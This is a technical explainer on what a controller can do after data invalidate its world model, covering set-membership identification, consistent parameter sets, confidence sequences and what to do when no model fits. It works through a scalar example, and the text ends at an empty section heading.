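# Acting robustly over the models that still fit the data after a world model is invalidated

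## What does an alarm against a world model prove, and what are the possible responses?

A world model is a rule that gives the next states or observations that can follow from a state and an action. It can be as small as an equation for how fast a room warms up, or large enough to cover the road and traffic around a self-driving car. A controller uses its world model to work out where each action could lead, and discards the actions that could break a limit. Any resulting guarantee applies to the model. When a measurement is impossible under the model, the guarantee no longer has a basis, but the system still has to act at the next time step.

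Engineers can respond to an alarm in two broad ways. They can switch to a baseline controller, a simple rule fixed in advance. Or they can have the controller work out which models still fit the data, choose actions that are acceptable under all of them, and rule out more models as data arrive. The second approach combines two older fields: system identification, which builds models from data, and robust control, which designs controllers that tolerate model errors.

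### The parts of a world model

A world model has a structure, parameters and a disturbance bound. The structure is the form of the equation: which quantities matter and how they combine. The parameters are the numbers in it, such as a vehicle's mass or the friction in a joint. The disturbance bound limits the effect of everything the equation leaves out, such as gusts of wind. Without this bound, no measurement could count against the model, because a large enough disturbance could account for any measurement.

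A system whose state is a single number already shows the difficulties:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with |w(t)| ≤ 1

The controller measures the state x and chooses the input u. The disturbance w is neither chosen nor foreseen by anyone. The state must stay between −4 and 4 and the input between −6 and 6. The number a determines how the state changes with no input. At a = 0.5 the state halves at every step, apart from the disturbance, and at any a above 1 it grows. The designer believes a is 0.5, but physically it could be anywhere from −2 to 2.

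Suppose the state is 2 and the controller applies no input. Under the designer's model the next state is 0.5 × 2 + w, so it must lie between 0 and 2. The sensor then reads 3.4. This would require w = 2.4, which exceeds the bound of 1, so the monitor raises an alarm.

### Invalidation as a feasibility question

Control engineers call this finding invalidation. The data invalidate a model if no combination of allowed parameter values and disturbances makes it reproduce the data exactly. *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification* (Hühnerbein, Wehbeh and Kerrigan, 2025) gives a general form of this definition for a model with a dynamics equation, a measurement equation, a set Θ of admissible parameters and a set W of admissible disturbances. A record of N inputs and outputs leaves the model "unfalsified" if and only if some θ in Θ and some disturbances w(0), …, w(N−1) in W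 bring every prediction error to zero. Ordinary system identification looks for the parameters that fit best, and a least-squares fit returns an answer however bad the model is. Checking whether suitable parameters and disturbances exist is a test of the model because the problem may have no solution.

What an alarm proves depends on which parameter values the model allows. With a fixed at 0.5, the reading of 3.4 invalidates the model. If the designer had let a take any value from −2 to 2, the same reading would have raised no alarm, since a = 1.7 reproduces it with no disturbance. The alarm therefore rules out the narrow model but not the wider family, and the controller can still use the models in that family that fit the data.

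Karl Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959, first published in German in 1934) bases the testing of theories on a single inference: if a theory implies a prediction and the prediction is false, then the theory is false. A successful prediction does not prove the theory true. Smith and Doyle brought this idea into robust control with a 1989 conference paper, *Model Invalidation*. The journal version, *Model Validation* (1992), says, despite its title, that "it is never possible to validate a model, only to invalidate it".

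Robust control needs a model with explicit bounds on both additive noise and perturbations, meaning errors in the dynamics. The popular identification methods of the time attributed the whole misfit to noise, but a linear model whose only uncertainty is additive noise cannot account for a loss of stability that the nominal model does not predict. In the scalar example, an engineer who attributes the 3.4 to a large disturbance still believes the system is stable, whereas one who attributes it to a may be dealing with an unstable one. Smith and Doyle therefore asked whether some noise signal and some perturbation, both within their bounds, exactly reproduce a given experimental record. Their test assumes nothing about the physical system, because all the assumptions are part of the model being tested. They worked with measurements in the frequency domain. *A time-domain approach to model validation*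 (Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues, 1994) then developed tests that run directly on records over time, the form in which a running controller receives its data.

An exact answer can take a lot of computation, and many tests check a condition that is only sufficient or only necessary for invalidation. Smith and Dullerud (2002), in *Nonlinear Functional Characterizations of Uncertainty in Model Validation*, look for sufficient conditions because they hold that only these lead to definite statements. A record that the model can reproduce only "corroborates" it. The noise and perturbation used to reproduce the record may not be the ones that occurred, and the next experiment may still invalidate the model.

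*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (Jin, Khajenejad and Yong, 2020) presents a one-sided test for systems with no known equation. The test uses noisy samples and a limit on how steeply the unknown function can change to construct an upper and a lower envelope that must contain the function. If a new record does not fit between the envelopes, the sampled system cannot have produced it. If the record does fit, the test is inconclusive, because many other functions also fit between the envelopes.

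Such tests need no description of what went wrong. Harirchi and Ozay (2017), in *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, count this as an advantage, since a system can fail or be attacked in infinitely many ways. However, the absence of an alarm proves little. They call a fault T-detectable if no record of length T could have come from both the healthy and the faulty system. A jump of a from 0.5 to 2 is not T-detectable for any T, because a state at 0 with no input and no disturbance stays at 0 under both values. From x = 2 with no input, however, one step is enough to tell them apart, because a = 2 leads to a state between 3 and 5 and a = 0.5 to one between 0 and 2.

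All of this assumes a hard bound on the disturbance. Without one, any data record is possible, and a statistical alarm means only that the data are less probable under the model than a chosen threshold, so a correct model will sometimes trigger it.

### What the alarm leaves open

If the sensor readings are correct, the alarm in the example proves that at least one of three claims is false: that the next state is a multiple a of the current one plus the input and a disturbance w, that a is 0.5, and that w never exceeds 1. The readings don't show which. The parameter may be wrong, with a = 2 and w = −0.6. The bound may be wrong, with a = 0.5 and w = 2.4. Or the structure may be wrong, since adding a term 0.6x² to the equation and keeping a = 0.5 gives a next state of 3.4 with no disturbance. If the sensor itself is suspect, the alarm could also be explained by a second reading that is 1.4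 too high.

In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, from his 1906 book, Pierre Duhem argues that a failed prediction shows that at least one of the propositions behind it is wrong, but not which one. Philosophers of science call this Duhem's problem. His example is Newton's theory that light consists of fast projectiles. Together with Newton's other assumptions, it implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Foucault found that it travels more slowly. For Duhem, this condemned the system as a whole but left the projectile hypothesis itself undecided. He thought physicists who cared enough about that hypothesis could have built a projectile optics that agreed with Foucault's result. Popper disagreed with Duhem about much else, but his view here is close. He writes that falsification applies to the theory together with the initial conditions, and that the investigator can often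 only guess which statement to change.

Smith and Doyle find the same ambiguity in engineering. An engineer sees only inputs and outputs, so the misfit between model and data can be attributed entirely to noise or entirely to perturbations. In practice, engineers run many experiments to distinguish the two. Smith and Doyle also suggest keeping the test running while a controller operates and recording the smallest size of noise and perturbation that would explain the data. A slow rise in that size suggests wear, and a sudden jump suggests a failure. In the scalar example, with a held at 0.5, the size is 2.4, and the allowed maximum is 1.

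The usual first response is to suspect the parameters. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025), which concerns simulation models that track a physical machine, recommends recalibrating the model once it fails. It concludes that the structure has changed only if no parameter values restore the fit, and it leaves the search for a new structure to other methods. Ladnik (2026), in *Adaptive Nonlinear Control with Online Identification and Receding-Horizon Optimization*, follows a similar order, but his supervisory program declares only *possible* structural inadequacy, because a short stretch of data generally cannot prove that the structure is wrong. In the scalar system, for example, starting from x = 2 with no input, some a between −2 and 2 and some allowed disturbance will explain any next state from −5 to 5, so a single reading of 3.4 cannot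 reveal a quadratic term.

### Two ways to act, and why the old baseline may fail

Switching to a baseline controller is the least demanding response to an alarm, and engineers can design and check the baseline long before anyone needs it. Ladnik's scheme keeps the plant under the previous policy, a backup stabilising controller or a safe baseline command while it re-estimates the parameters. If the new parameters still do not fit the data, the supervisor enters a predefined safe mode, which may mean a conservative backup controller, a smaller operating range or a full stop.

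But they have to check the baseline against something, and often that is the model that has just failed. Suppose the baseline for the scalar system is the rule u = −0.5x. Under the designer's model, this rule is provably safe. The input cancels the 0.5x term exactly, so the next state equals the disturbance. The state therefore stays between −1 and 1 from the next step on, and the size of the input never exceeds 2 from any permitted starting point. After the alarm, at x = 3.4, the rule gives an input of −1.7. If a is really 2, the next state is 6.8 − 1.7 + w, which is between 4.1 and 6.1, so the state exceeds its limit of 4 whatever the disturbance.

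Other explanations of the same reading give other outcomes:

| What was wrong | How the 3.4 came about | Next state from 3.4 under u = −0.5x |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | a = 2, w = −0.6 | 4.1 to 6.1 |
| Parameter | a = 1.2, w = 1 | 1.4 to 3.4 |
| Bound | a = 0.5, w = 2.4 | −2.4 to 2.4, if 2.4 is the true bound |
| Structure | extra term 0.6x², w = 0 | 5.9 to 7.9 |

With a = 1.2, the old baseline never lets the state exceed 3.8 from any permitted starting point, so it would have been a good choice. But the controller cannot tell from its single reading which row applies.

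The baseline's safety proof was valid, but it assumed a = 0.5, one of the claims that the alarm put in doubt. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, shows how such a proof depends on its world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step over n steps, then a policy proved safe relative to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 0.01 and n = 100 this bound is about 37 per cent, and after an alarm we can no longer assume that ε is small for the old model. This problem does not affect a baseline whose safety does not depend on the doubtful claims, such as a mechanical brake that holds whatever the value of a.

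The robust response starts from the consistent set, which contains all candidate models that the data have not ruled out. The controller looks for an action that respects the limits under all of these surviving models. *Dynamic Output-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Dissipativity and H₂ Performance* (2025) applies this approach to linear systems with many state variables. It defines the set of all pairs of system matrices that can explain a recorded experiment for some disturbance within a known bound, and it designs the controller from that set without first choosing a best estimate.

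In the scalar example, a = 1.2 and a = 2 both still fit the data, but they call for different inputs. An input of −6 at x = 3.4 is a sensible brake if a = 2, but if a = 1.2 it pushes the state past zero to about −1.9, plus or minus the disturbance. Choosing an action that works for several models normally means losing some performance, and if the models differ too much, there may be no action that works for all of them.

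The robust response also makes assumptions. A consistent set made up of values of *a* assumes the linear equation and the bound of 1. If the quadratic row of the table is the true one, every model in the set is wrong, and the controller will detect this only from further data. The designer can guard against this by admitting more structures or a larger bound from the start, but doing so makes the controller more cautious.

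The consistent set is also useful to a designer who prefers the baseline. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues that calibrated probabilities cannot make up for a missing variable or a wrong structure, so the system should check at run time whether the model still applies and whether the backup is still feasible. After an alarm, the backup can be checked with the surviving models but not with the old one. In the scalar example, the case a = 2 is enough to reject the baseline u = −0.5x before the controller applies it.

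## Which models survive the data, and how is the set computed?

A controller has to work out which models survive the data before it can check an input or a backup rule against them. In the scalar system, if the state went from x(t) to x(t+1) under the input u(t), a candidate value of a implies that the disturbance was x(t+1) − a·x(t) − u(t). The candidate survives if that number lies between −1 and 1. For the reading of 3.4, which followed x = 2 and u = 0, the implied disturbance is 3.4 − 2a, so a must lie between 1.2 and 2.2. The designer already knew that a is at most 2, which leaves the interval from 1.2 to 2.

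Now suppose the controller applies u = −5.44, which cancels the movement that the midpoint 1.6 predicts, and the next state is −0.04. The implied disturbance is 5.4 − 3.4a, so a lies between about 1.29 and 1.88. This rules out both 1.2 and 2, which called for quite different inputs after the alarm.

A transition from state x limits a to a window of width 2/|x|, because the disturbance range has width 2 and the equation multiplies a by x. The window is 0.59 wide from x = 3.4 and 50 wide from x = −0.04, so a controller that has just brought the state close to zero learns little or nothing about a from the next reading.

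### The general recursion

The same computation works with many states and parameters. Let θ be the vector of unknown parameters, A(θ) and B(θ) the matrices that multiply the state and the input, W the set of allowed disturbances and Θ(0) the prior set, meaning the parameter values that the designer considered possible before any data. Each transition defines the set of parameters that could have produced it:

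Δ(t) = { θ : x(t+1) − A(θ)x(t) − B(θ)u(t) ∈ W }

The controller then intersects this set with what it had before:

Θ(t+1) = Θ(t) ∩ Δ(t)

Θ(t) is the consistent set at time t. If linear inequalities describe W and the equation is linear in θ, every inequality on the disturbance becomes a linear inequality on θ, and the consistent set is a polytope, a region with flat faces. If W sets an upper and a lower limit on the disturbance to each of n state variables, each transition adds 2n inequalities. The equation can still be nonlinear in the state. The controller could treat the coefficient of the x² term from the earlier example as a second unknown beside a, and the inequalities would still be linear.

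Engineers call the method set-membership identification. *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) traces it to Bertsekas in 1971 and to Fogel and Huang in 1982. *Dual adaptive MPC using an exact set-membership reformulation* (Parsi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) credits Milanese and Vicino, who surveyed the field in 1991. MPC is model predictive control, in which the controller makes a new short plan at every step. The notation above follows *Robust MPC with recursive model update* (Lorenzen, Cannon and Allgöwer), which notes that the pioneering results of the 1960s assumed a limit on the disturbance summed over time, and that limits on each component came in the 1980s.

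The recursion never removes the true parameter θ* if Θ(0) contains it and every disturbance stays within W. The real transition obeys x(t+1) = A(θ*)x(t) + B(θ*)u(t) + w(t), so x(t+1) − A(θ*)x(t) − B(θ*)u(t) equals w(t), which lies in W. Hence θ* is in every Δ(t). Since Θ(t+1) is the intersection of Θ(t) and Δ(t), and θ* starts in Θ(0), it is in every later set.

The argument doesn't rely on probability, so the disturbances can be correlated, have a non-zero average, or even be chosen by an opponent. The inputs can depend on past data in any way. But the proof does require every disturbance to stay within the bound. In the example where a = 0.5 and a single disturbance reached 2.4, the reading of 3.4 removes the true value and leaves the interval from 1.2 to 2, which contains only wrong values. Later readings cannot restore 0.5 because the set can only shrink, but they may empty it and so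 reveal the mistake.

In the inequalities above, θ multiplies the measured state, so sensor errors make its coefficient wrong. Tanaskovic, Fagiano and colleagues avoid this in *Adaptive model predictive control with exploring property for constrained linear systems* (2013) by predicting the output from past inputs alone, which the controller knows exactly. They can then add the bound on the sensor noise to the bound on the disturbance. However, predicting from past inputs alone restricts their method to stable systems.

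### Keeping the description small

An interval has two ends no matter how many readings went into it. With two unknown parameters things are already harder. Suppose the input also has an unknown effect, so that x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t), with b somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The transition that set off the alarm had no input, so it gives a between 1.2 and 2 as before and no information about b. The transition to −0.04 requires

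−1.04 ≤ 3.4a − 5.44b ≤ 0.96

In the plane of a and b this is a slanted strip. Together with the limits on a, it leaves a parallelogram with corners at about (1.2, 0.57), (1.2, 0.94), (2, 1.07) and (2, 1.44). Every a from 1.2 to 2 still fits the reading for some b, so the reading limits only which values of b can go with each a. When b was known, the same reading cut the range of a by a quarter.

Each further transition adds another strip, which can give the polygon two more sides. Tanaskovic and colleagues write that the number of faces in general grows linearly with time. A controller can find redundant faces by solving one linear program per face (a linear program maximises a linear quantity under linear inequalities, and standard software solves it quickly). Removing these faces shortens the list but puts no limit on its length, and a controller that runs for months will eventually run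 out of memory or of time between samples.

Lorenzen and colleagues therefore fix the number of faces and their directions in advance and let the data change only their positions. For each direction, the controller solves a linear program to find how far the part of the old set that satisfies the new inequalities extends in that direction, and moves the face there. In the example with a and b, a natural choice is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Four linear programs, one for each side, give a from 1.2 to 2 and b from 0.57 to 1.44.

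The box has an area of 0.69, against 0.29 for the parallelogram. It contains, for example, the pair a = 2, b = 0.57, which would need a disturbance of −3.72 to explain the last reading. The next update starts from the box, so this pair stays in the set unless a later reading also excludes it. The true parameter stays in the set too, because Lorenzen and colleagues prove that the new set always contains the exact intersection of the old set with the new inequalities. They also prove that the new set never extends beyond the old one. The larger set makes the controller more cautious.

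Three changes can make the computed set tighter. Lorenzen and colleagues suggest processing several transitions together. Parsi and colleagues reuse a window of recent transitions in every update, because a strip that cut off little of the box when it arrived can cut off more once other transitions have shrunk the box. The designer can also add more face directions. One of Parsi and colleagues' two variants checks its constraints at the corners of the set, so they restrict it to boxes, whose corners are easy to compute. But a box for 20 parameters has 40 faces and over a million corners.

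An ellipsoid needs only a centre and a symmetric matrix, which comes to 230 numbers for 20 parameters. The smallest ellipse around the parallelogram has an area of about 0.46, which is less than the box's because the ellipse can tilt with the strip. But an ellipsoid cut by a strip is no longer an ellipsoid, so at each update the controller must enclose the remainder in a new one, which again includes some models the data had ruled out. Lorenzen and colleagues expect ellipsoids to be more conservative than their polytopes but to scale better with dimension.

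The controller can also use a zonotope, a polytope made by adding up line segments, and store only its centre and the segments. Our parallelogram is a zonotope with two segments, so this format describes it exactly. But another strip would usually cut it into a shape that is not a zonotope, and enclosing that shape in a new zonotope brings back the same loss. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* (Xu and Li, 2024) mentions both formats as computationally efficient versions of the exact method. When Li and colleagues wrote, nobody had worked out how fast such approximate sets shrink, and the rates below are for the exact set.

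### How fast the set shrinks

The set shrinks only if the data vary enough. Tanaskovic and colleagues use an earlier result by Bai, Tempo and Cho that makes this precise. For p unknown parameters and a disturbance bound ε, take p transitions and write the state and input of each as a column of a square matrix Φ. The volume of the consistent set is then at most

(2ε)^p / |det Φ|

With one unknown, this is the window width 2/|x|. In the example with a and b, the columns are (2, 0) and (3.4, −5.44), the determinant is −10.88, and the bound is 4/10.88, or about 0.37. This equals the area of the parallelogram before the prior limit a ≤ 2 reduces it to 0.29.

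If the controller always applies u = −1.6x, every column is a multiple of (1, −1.6), so the determinant is zero and the bound is infinite. The data limit a − 1.6b but leave a and b free to move together along the strip, so even a very long run may not be enough to distinguish them. Identification theory requires persistent excitation, meaning that over every stretch of some fixed length the states and inputs together cover all directions by at least a fixed amount. Lorenzen and colleagues show that if this holds, and the disturbances are independent and range over all of W, the set shrinks to a single point with probability one.

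To see how quickly the set shrinks, suppose an engineer could reset the scalar system to x = 2 before every reading, and let the disturbances be independent and uniform between −1 and 1. A reading with disturbance w gives a window that starts (1 − w)/2 below the true a and ends (1 + w)/2 above it. A disturbance close to −1 therefore puts the upper end very near the true value, and a disturbance close to +1 puts the lower end very near it. After T readings, the expected width of the set is 2/(T + 1).

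| Readings | Expected width of the consistent set | Width of a 95 per cent least-squares interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.011 |

Least squares averages the readings, so its error shrinks like 1/√T. The consistent set depends on the most extreme disturbances, and the gap between the largest disturbance so far and the disturbance bound shrinks like 1/T.

Li and colleagues proved the first rate of this kind for dynamical systems, where each state depends on earlier disturbances. With n states and m inputs, the diameter of the set, the largest distance between two surviving models, is with high probability at most of order

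n^1.5 (n + m)² / T

up to logarithmic factors. The disturbances must be independent, with zero mean, and must stay within a box. They must also come arbitrarily close to both limits in every coordinate, with a probability that falls no faster than in proportion to the distance from the limit. Uniform and truncated Gaussian disturbances satisfy this. Finally, the states and inputs must stay bounded and excite all directions, which a robust controller can achieve by adding a small random signal to its input. An error bound for least squares is of order √(n + m)/√T, which is worse in T but much better in the number of states and inputs.

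The dependence on dimension is the bound's main weakness for a controller that has just had an alarm. The bound describes behaviour after many readings, and for a system with several states it may give no useful guarantee for the first few dozen. Li and colleagues suspect that their proof overstates the effect of dimension, because the effect does not appear in their simulations. In a simulation of the linearised flight dynamics of a Boeing 747, their sets were smaller than 90 per cent confidence regions from least squares and shrank faster. Some of that advantage may arise because the formulas for the least-squares regions tend to have conservative constants.

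Xu and Li extend the rates to disturbances bounded by any convex set W. If W has flat faces, uniform and truncated Gaussian disturbances still give a rate of 1/T. If W is a ball in n dimensions, the proved rate drops to T to the power −2/(n+1), because disturbances rarely land close to any particular point of a curved surface. For more than three states, this is slower than least squares. In their simulations the ball did only slightly worse than a shape with flat faces, so this bound also looks pessimistic. Replacing the ball with a polytope around it would make the inequalities linear again, but it enlarges W. When they put a square, an octagon or a 16-sided polygon around a disc, polygons with fewer sides gave larger sets of surviving models.

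If the assumed disturbance bound is too large, the set never shrinks to the true parameter. In the reset experiment, if the designer of the scalar system had allowed disturbances up to 2 when they never exceed 1, the set would narrow to a width of 1 around the true a and then stop. Li and colleagues prove that, in general, the leftover size is proportional to the overestimate. They also try learning the bound from data, starting from the smallest bound under which some parameter still explains every reading, much as Smith and Doyle proposed for monitoring. This estimate can never exceed the true bound, so using it directly can exclude the true parameter. In the scalar example, the two readings so far fit a = 1.63 with disturbances of at most 0.14. A controller that took 0.14 as the bound would keep only that value and almost certainly exclude the true one. Li and colleagues therefore add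 a margin that shrinks as data accumulate, and the true parameter then stays in the set only with high probability.

Similar rates hold for some nonlinear systems. Yi, Lu and Yu (2026), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Bilinear Systems Identification under Bounded Noises*, study systems in which the input multiplies the state. They prove that the number of readings needed for an error ε grows roughly as 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² under unbounded noise. In their simulations, the sets were smaller than least-squares confidence regions at the 90, 10 and even 1 per cent levels, although a 1 per cent region hardly ever contains the true parameters. However, their proof assumes random inputs that don't react to the state, which a controller whose model has just been invalidated cannot safely use. *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (2026) bounds the probability that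 the set is still larger than a given size for a broader class of nonlinear systems, again assuming independent disturbances that come close to their limits.

### When the disturbance has no hard bound

If the disturbance is Gaussian, the recursion above rules out no models. To rule out any, designers have to accept a small probability of excluding the true one. *Beyond Bounded Noise* (Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues, 2026) bounds the sample covariance of the noise, which limits the noise over the whole record instead of at each step. The resulting set contains the true parameters with high probability and, under conditions given in the paper, converges to them. A robust controller can use the set directly.

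The coverage of an ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval is guaranteed only at one sample size, chosen beforehand. If a controller computes a new interval after every reading and the data keep coming, then with probability one some interval will miss the true value. If the controller also intersects its intervals, as the recursion does, a single miss permanently excludes the true value.

A 95 per cent confidence sequence is a series of sets, one for each time, that all contain the true parameter with probability at least 0.95. The usual way to build one is to test every candidate value continually and keep those that no test has rejected. The tests use e-processes, which behave like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against a candidate in a game that is fair if the candidate is true. In that case the wealth has no tendency to grow, and by Ville's inequality (1939) the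 probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α, which is 0.05 here. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) defines the confidence sequence as all the parameter values whose e-process is below 1/α. The guarantee needs Ville's inequality only at the true value, because excluding any other value is not an error.

For the scalar system with Gaussian disturbances of standard deviation σ, a suitable e-process has a simple formula. Let r(s) = x(s+1) − u(s) − a₀·x(s) be the disturbance that a candidate a₀ implies at step s, let S be the sum of x(s)·r(s), and let V be the sum of x(s)². Then

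E = (1 + V/σ²)^(−1/2) · exp( S² / (2σ²(V + σ²)) )

This is the probability density of the data averaged over alternatives to a₀, drawn from a normal distribution with mean a₀ and standard deviation 1, divided by the density under a₀. The bet stays fair even when the inputs depend on earlier readings, because the controller knows x(s) and chooses u(s) before the disturbance w(s) occurs.

With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the controller drops a candidate when its E reaches 20. After the reading of 3.4, the designer's value of 0.5 has an E of about 12,400, and the surviving values run from 0.93 to 2. After the reading of −0.04, they run from 1.21 to 2. An ordinary 95 per cent interval from the same two readings would run from 1.37 to 1.87. The surviving range is wider because it has to stay valid even if the controller checks after every reading, stops at any time and intersects each set with all the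 earlier ones.

### Pruning a finite list

Sometimes the designer has a list of specific models instead of a range of parameters, perhaps one for normal operation and one for each known fault. The consistent set is then the part of the list that still fits. There is no geometry to approximate, and the models can differ in structure or in their disturbance bounds. For each one the controller computes the disturbance that each reading would have required. Here are the explanations of the alarm from the earlier table, together with the designer's model and a = 1.6:

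| Model | Disturbance needed for 3.4 | Disturbance needed for −0.04 | Allowed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 (designer's model) | 2.4 | 3.70 | 1 | removed by the alarm |
| a = 1.2 | 1 | 1.32 | 1 | removed by the next reading |
| a = 1.6 | 0.2 | −0.04 | 1 | survives |
| a = 2 | −0.6 | −1.40 | 1 | removed by the next reading |
| a = 0.5 with a larger bound | 2.4 | 3.70 | 2.4 | removed by the next reading |
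| a = 0.5 with an extra 0.6x² | 0 | −3.24 | 1 | removed by the next reading |

One more reading distinguished between a wrong parameter, a wrong bound and a wrong structure, which the alarm alone could not do. But the list has gaps, so if the true value is 1.7, then 1.6 survives for now, and a later reading will probably rule it out and leave no candidates. A designer can avoid this by giving each entry a range of values, so that each fault has its own small consistent set.

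Jin, Baharisangari and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Model Discrimination of Switched Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Inference*, do something similar for models known only through samples. Each model on their list pairs unknown dynamics with an unknown task, such as what a nearby driver intends to do. As in the envelope test for systems with no known equation, they use the samples to construct an enlarged version of each model, and at run time their algorithm discards the models that new observations contradict. As in T-detectability, they also compute a record length T that is enough to tell two models apart, because if the enlarged versions cannot produce the same record of that length, neither can the real ones. In their examples, with vehicles and robot arms, using the task as well as the dynamics made it much quicker to tell the models apart.

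The statistical version removes a model from the list when its e-process reaches 1/α. The threshold does not depend on the length of the list, because the only error that matters is removing the true model, which happens only if that model's own e-process reaches 1/α.

In *Sequential model confidence sets*, Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2024) instead try to keep the models that forecast best, without assuming that any model on the list is true. They score each model's forecasts and keep a set that, with probability at least 1 − α, contains all the best-scoring models at all times simultaneously. Because several models can be best, they do need corrections for multiple tests. They also have to decide what "best" means over time. In one of their simulations, a forecaster is ideal on six days of the week and slightly worse than some others on Sundays. The set would eventually exclude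 this forecaster if "best" meant best at every moment, but would keep it if "best" meant best on average. In their case study on wind gusts, they ask which methods have the best average so far, and some methods that had dropped out of the set came back later.

Choosing models by the best average so far suits forecasting, where someone has to pick from the available models anyway, but it is less suited to a controller that needs a guarantee. Some model always has the best average, so there is no alarm when every model on the list is wrong, and the best of them may still predict too badly to keep the state between −4 and 4.

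## What if the world has changed or no model fits all the data?

Checking candidate models against the data can rule out all of them. Suppose the log of the scalar system also holds a transition from before the alarm, in which the state was 2, the controller applied no input, and the next state was 1.0. The implied disturbance is 1 − 2a, so a must lie between 0 and 1, and the designer's value of 0.5 reproduces the reading with no disturbance. The reading of 3.4 that set off the alarm requires a between 1.2 and 2. No value lies in both ranges, so the consistent set is empty.

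A more flexible equation would not help. Both transitions started from x = 2 with u = 0, so any function of the state and input would predict the same outcome for both. Disturbances of at most 1 could then make the outcomes differ by at most 2, but they differ by 2.4. Either the disturbance bound is too small, a sensor reading is wrong, or something the equation treats as fixed or leaves out changed between the two transitions.

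The engineer has to decide how much weight to give the old reading. If the system has not changed and only the bound was wrong, both readings are evidence about the same value of a. If a has changed, the old reading describes the system only as it was before the change.

### Keeping all the data and raising the bound

The smallest disturbance bound under which some a fits both readings is 1.2, and the only value that fits is then a = 1.1, with disturbances of −1.2 and 1.2. A controller based on this result would apply u = −1.1x, which is −3.74 at x = 3.4, and would predict a next state between −1.2 and 1.2. But if a has changed to 2 and the old bound of 1 was right, the next state lies between 2.06 and 4.06, which can exceed the limit of 4.

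Hühnerbein and colleagues call this kind of calculation optimistic. They prove that the optimistic value never falls as data arrive, because each new reading adds a constraint. The data rule out any model with a bound smaller than this value.

Their pessimistic calculation looks for the smallest set that contains every disturbance record the data allow for the chosen parameters. If the controller measures the state exactly, each value of a allows only one record, and the two calculations agree. If each of the four state readings can instead be wrong by up to 0.1, then with a = 1.1 the disturbance behind the reading of 3.4 could be anything from 0.99 to 1.41, and the one behind the reading of 1.0 anything from −1.41 to −0.99. The optimistic bound is then 0.99 and the pessimistic bound is 1.41. Since 0.99 is less than the designer's bound of 1, sensor errors of 0.1 would be enough to remove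 the contradiction.

Hühnerbein and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that the pessimistic value is never below the optimistic one. If the measurements are too few to pin the disturbances down, the possible records are unbounded and the pessimistic problem has no solution. They tested both calculations on a simulated pendulum on a cart, using a linear model and treating the error from ignoring the nonlinearity as the disturbance. As they added data, the optimistic value only grew, while the pessimistic value rose and fell but stayed above it.

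Neither value is a safe bound on future disturbances. The optimistic one needs an added margin, like the one Li and colleagues use. The pessimistic one covers the recorded disturbances only for the chosen a. If a is still 0.5 and one disturbance reached 2.4, then 1.41 is too small. *Data-Driven Robust MPC for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Set-Membership Learning* (2026) uses simulation to compare a correct bound with one about 2.2 times too large and one about a quarter of the right size. Both wrong bounds gave worse control. The small one also failed to cover all the disturbances, which made the controller's set of models unreliable.

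The optimistic value is more useful as a warning sign. With the right structure and constant parameters, it rises towards the true bound and levels off. In the example, suppose the controller applies u = −5.44 at x = 3.4 and the next state is again −0.04. Fitting all three readings requires a bound of 1.37, up from 1.2, with a at about 1.19, while fitting only the last two requires 0.14. This difference is evidence of a change, though three readings can't rule out an unchanged system with disturbances as large as 1.37.

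### Discarding data

The opposite repair keeps the bound at 1 and drops the older reading, which leaves a between 1.2 and 2. Tanaskovic, Fagiano and Gligorovski (2017), in *Adaptive model predictive control for constrained, linear time varying systems*, suggest this kind of response to a sudden change. They read an empty set as a sign that the data have invalidated the initial assumptions, and propose restarting from the prior set. How much to discard matters a great deal at x = 3.4:

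| Response to the empty set | Values of a | Disturbance bound | Inputs that keep the next state between −4 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both readings and raise the bound | 1.1 | 1.2 | −6 to −0.94 |
| Keep only the alarm reading | 1.2 to 2 | 1 | −6 to −3.8 |
| Keep neither reading | −2 to 2 | 1 | none |
| Keep a = 0.5 and blame one large disturbance | 0.5 | 2.4 | −3.3 to −0.1 |

If the controller restarts from the prior set alone, no input is acceptable, so it should also use the reading that triggered the alarm when it builds the new set. A wide prior set can even contain models that no controller could stabilise, for instance if the input might have no effect. *Online Stabilization of Unknown Linear Time-Varying Systems* (2023) suggests ignoring such models, on the assumption that the real system can be stabilised.

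An input between −6 and −3.8 is acceptable whether the engineer raises the bound to 1.2 or drops the old reading, so the controller can act before anyone decides between them. It is not acceptable if a is still 0.5 and disturbances can reach 2.4, because the state could then fall below −4. No input is acceptable both in that case and when a = 2, so someone has to judge whether a disturbance that large is plausible.

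Using a moving window of recent data often doesn't make a controller forget old data. *Adaptive robust predictive control with sample-based persistent excitation* (2022) takes the models that fit a window of recent transitions and intersects them with the previous set, so the set can only shrink, and a model that a reading excluded years ago stays excluded. *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control* (2020) also tests models against only the last few transitions when it updates its set. To forget, a controller must also drop the old set and rebuild from the initial one.

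If a controller forgets readings by age while holding the state near zero, its memory soon fills with readings that hardly restrict a, and the set grows back to the whole range from −2 to 2. Leung, Hota and Paré (2024), in *Online Identification of Time-Varying Systems Using Excitation Sets and Change Point Detection*, avoid this by selecting data points for how informative they are and resetting the memory only when a statistical test detects a change. Their method gives a least-squares estimate rather than a consistent set, and they tested it on simulated epidemics spreading through a network. A set-based controller could select data and reset its memory in the same way, but there would be a delay before the test detected a change.

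### Letting old data loosen with age

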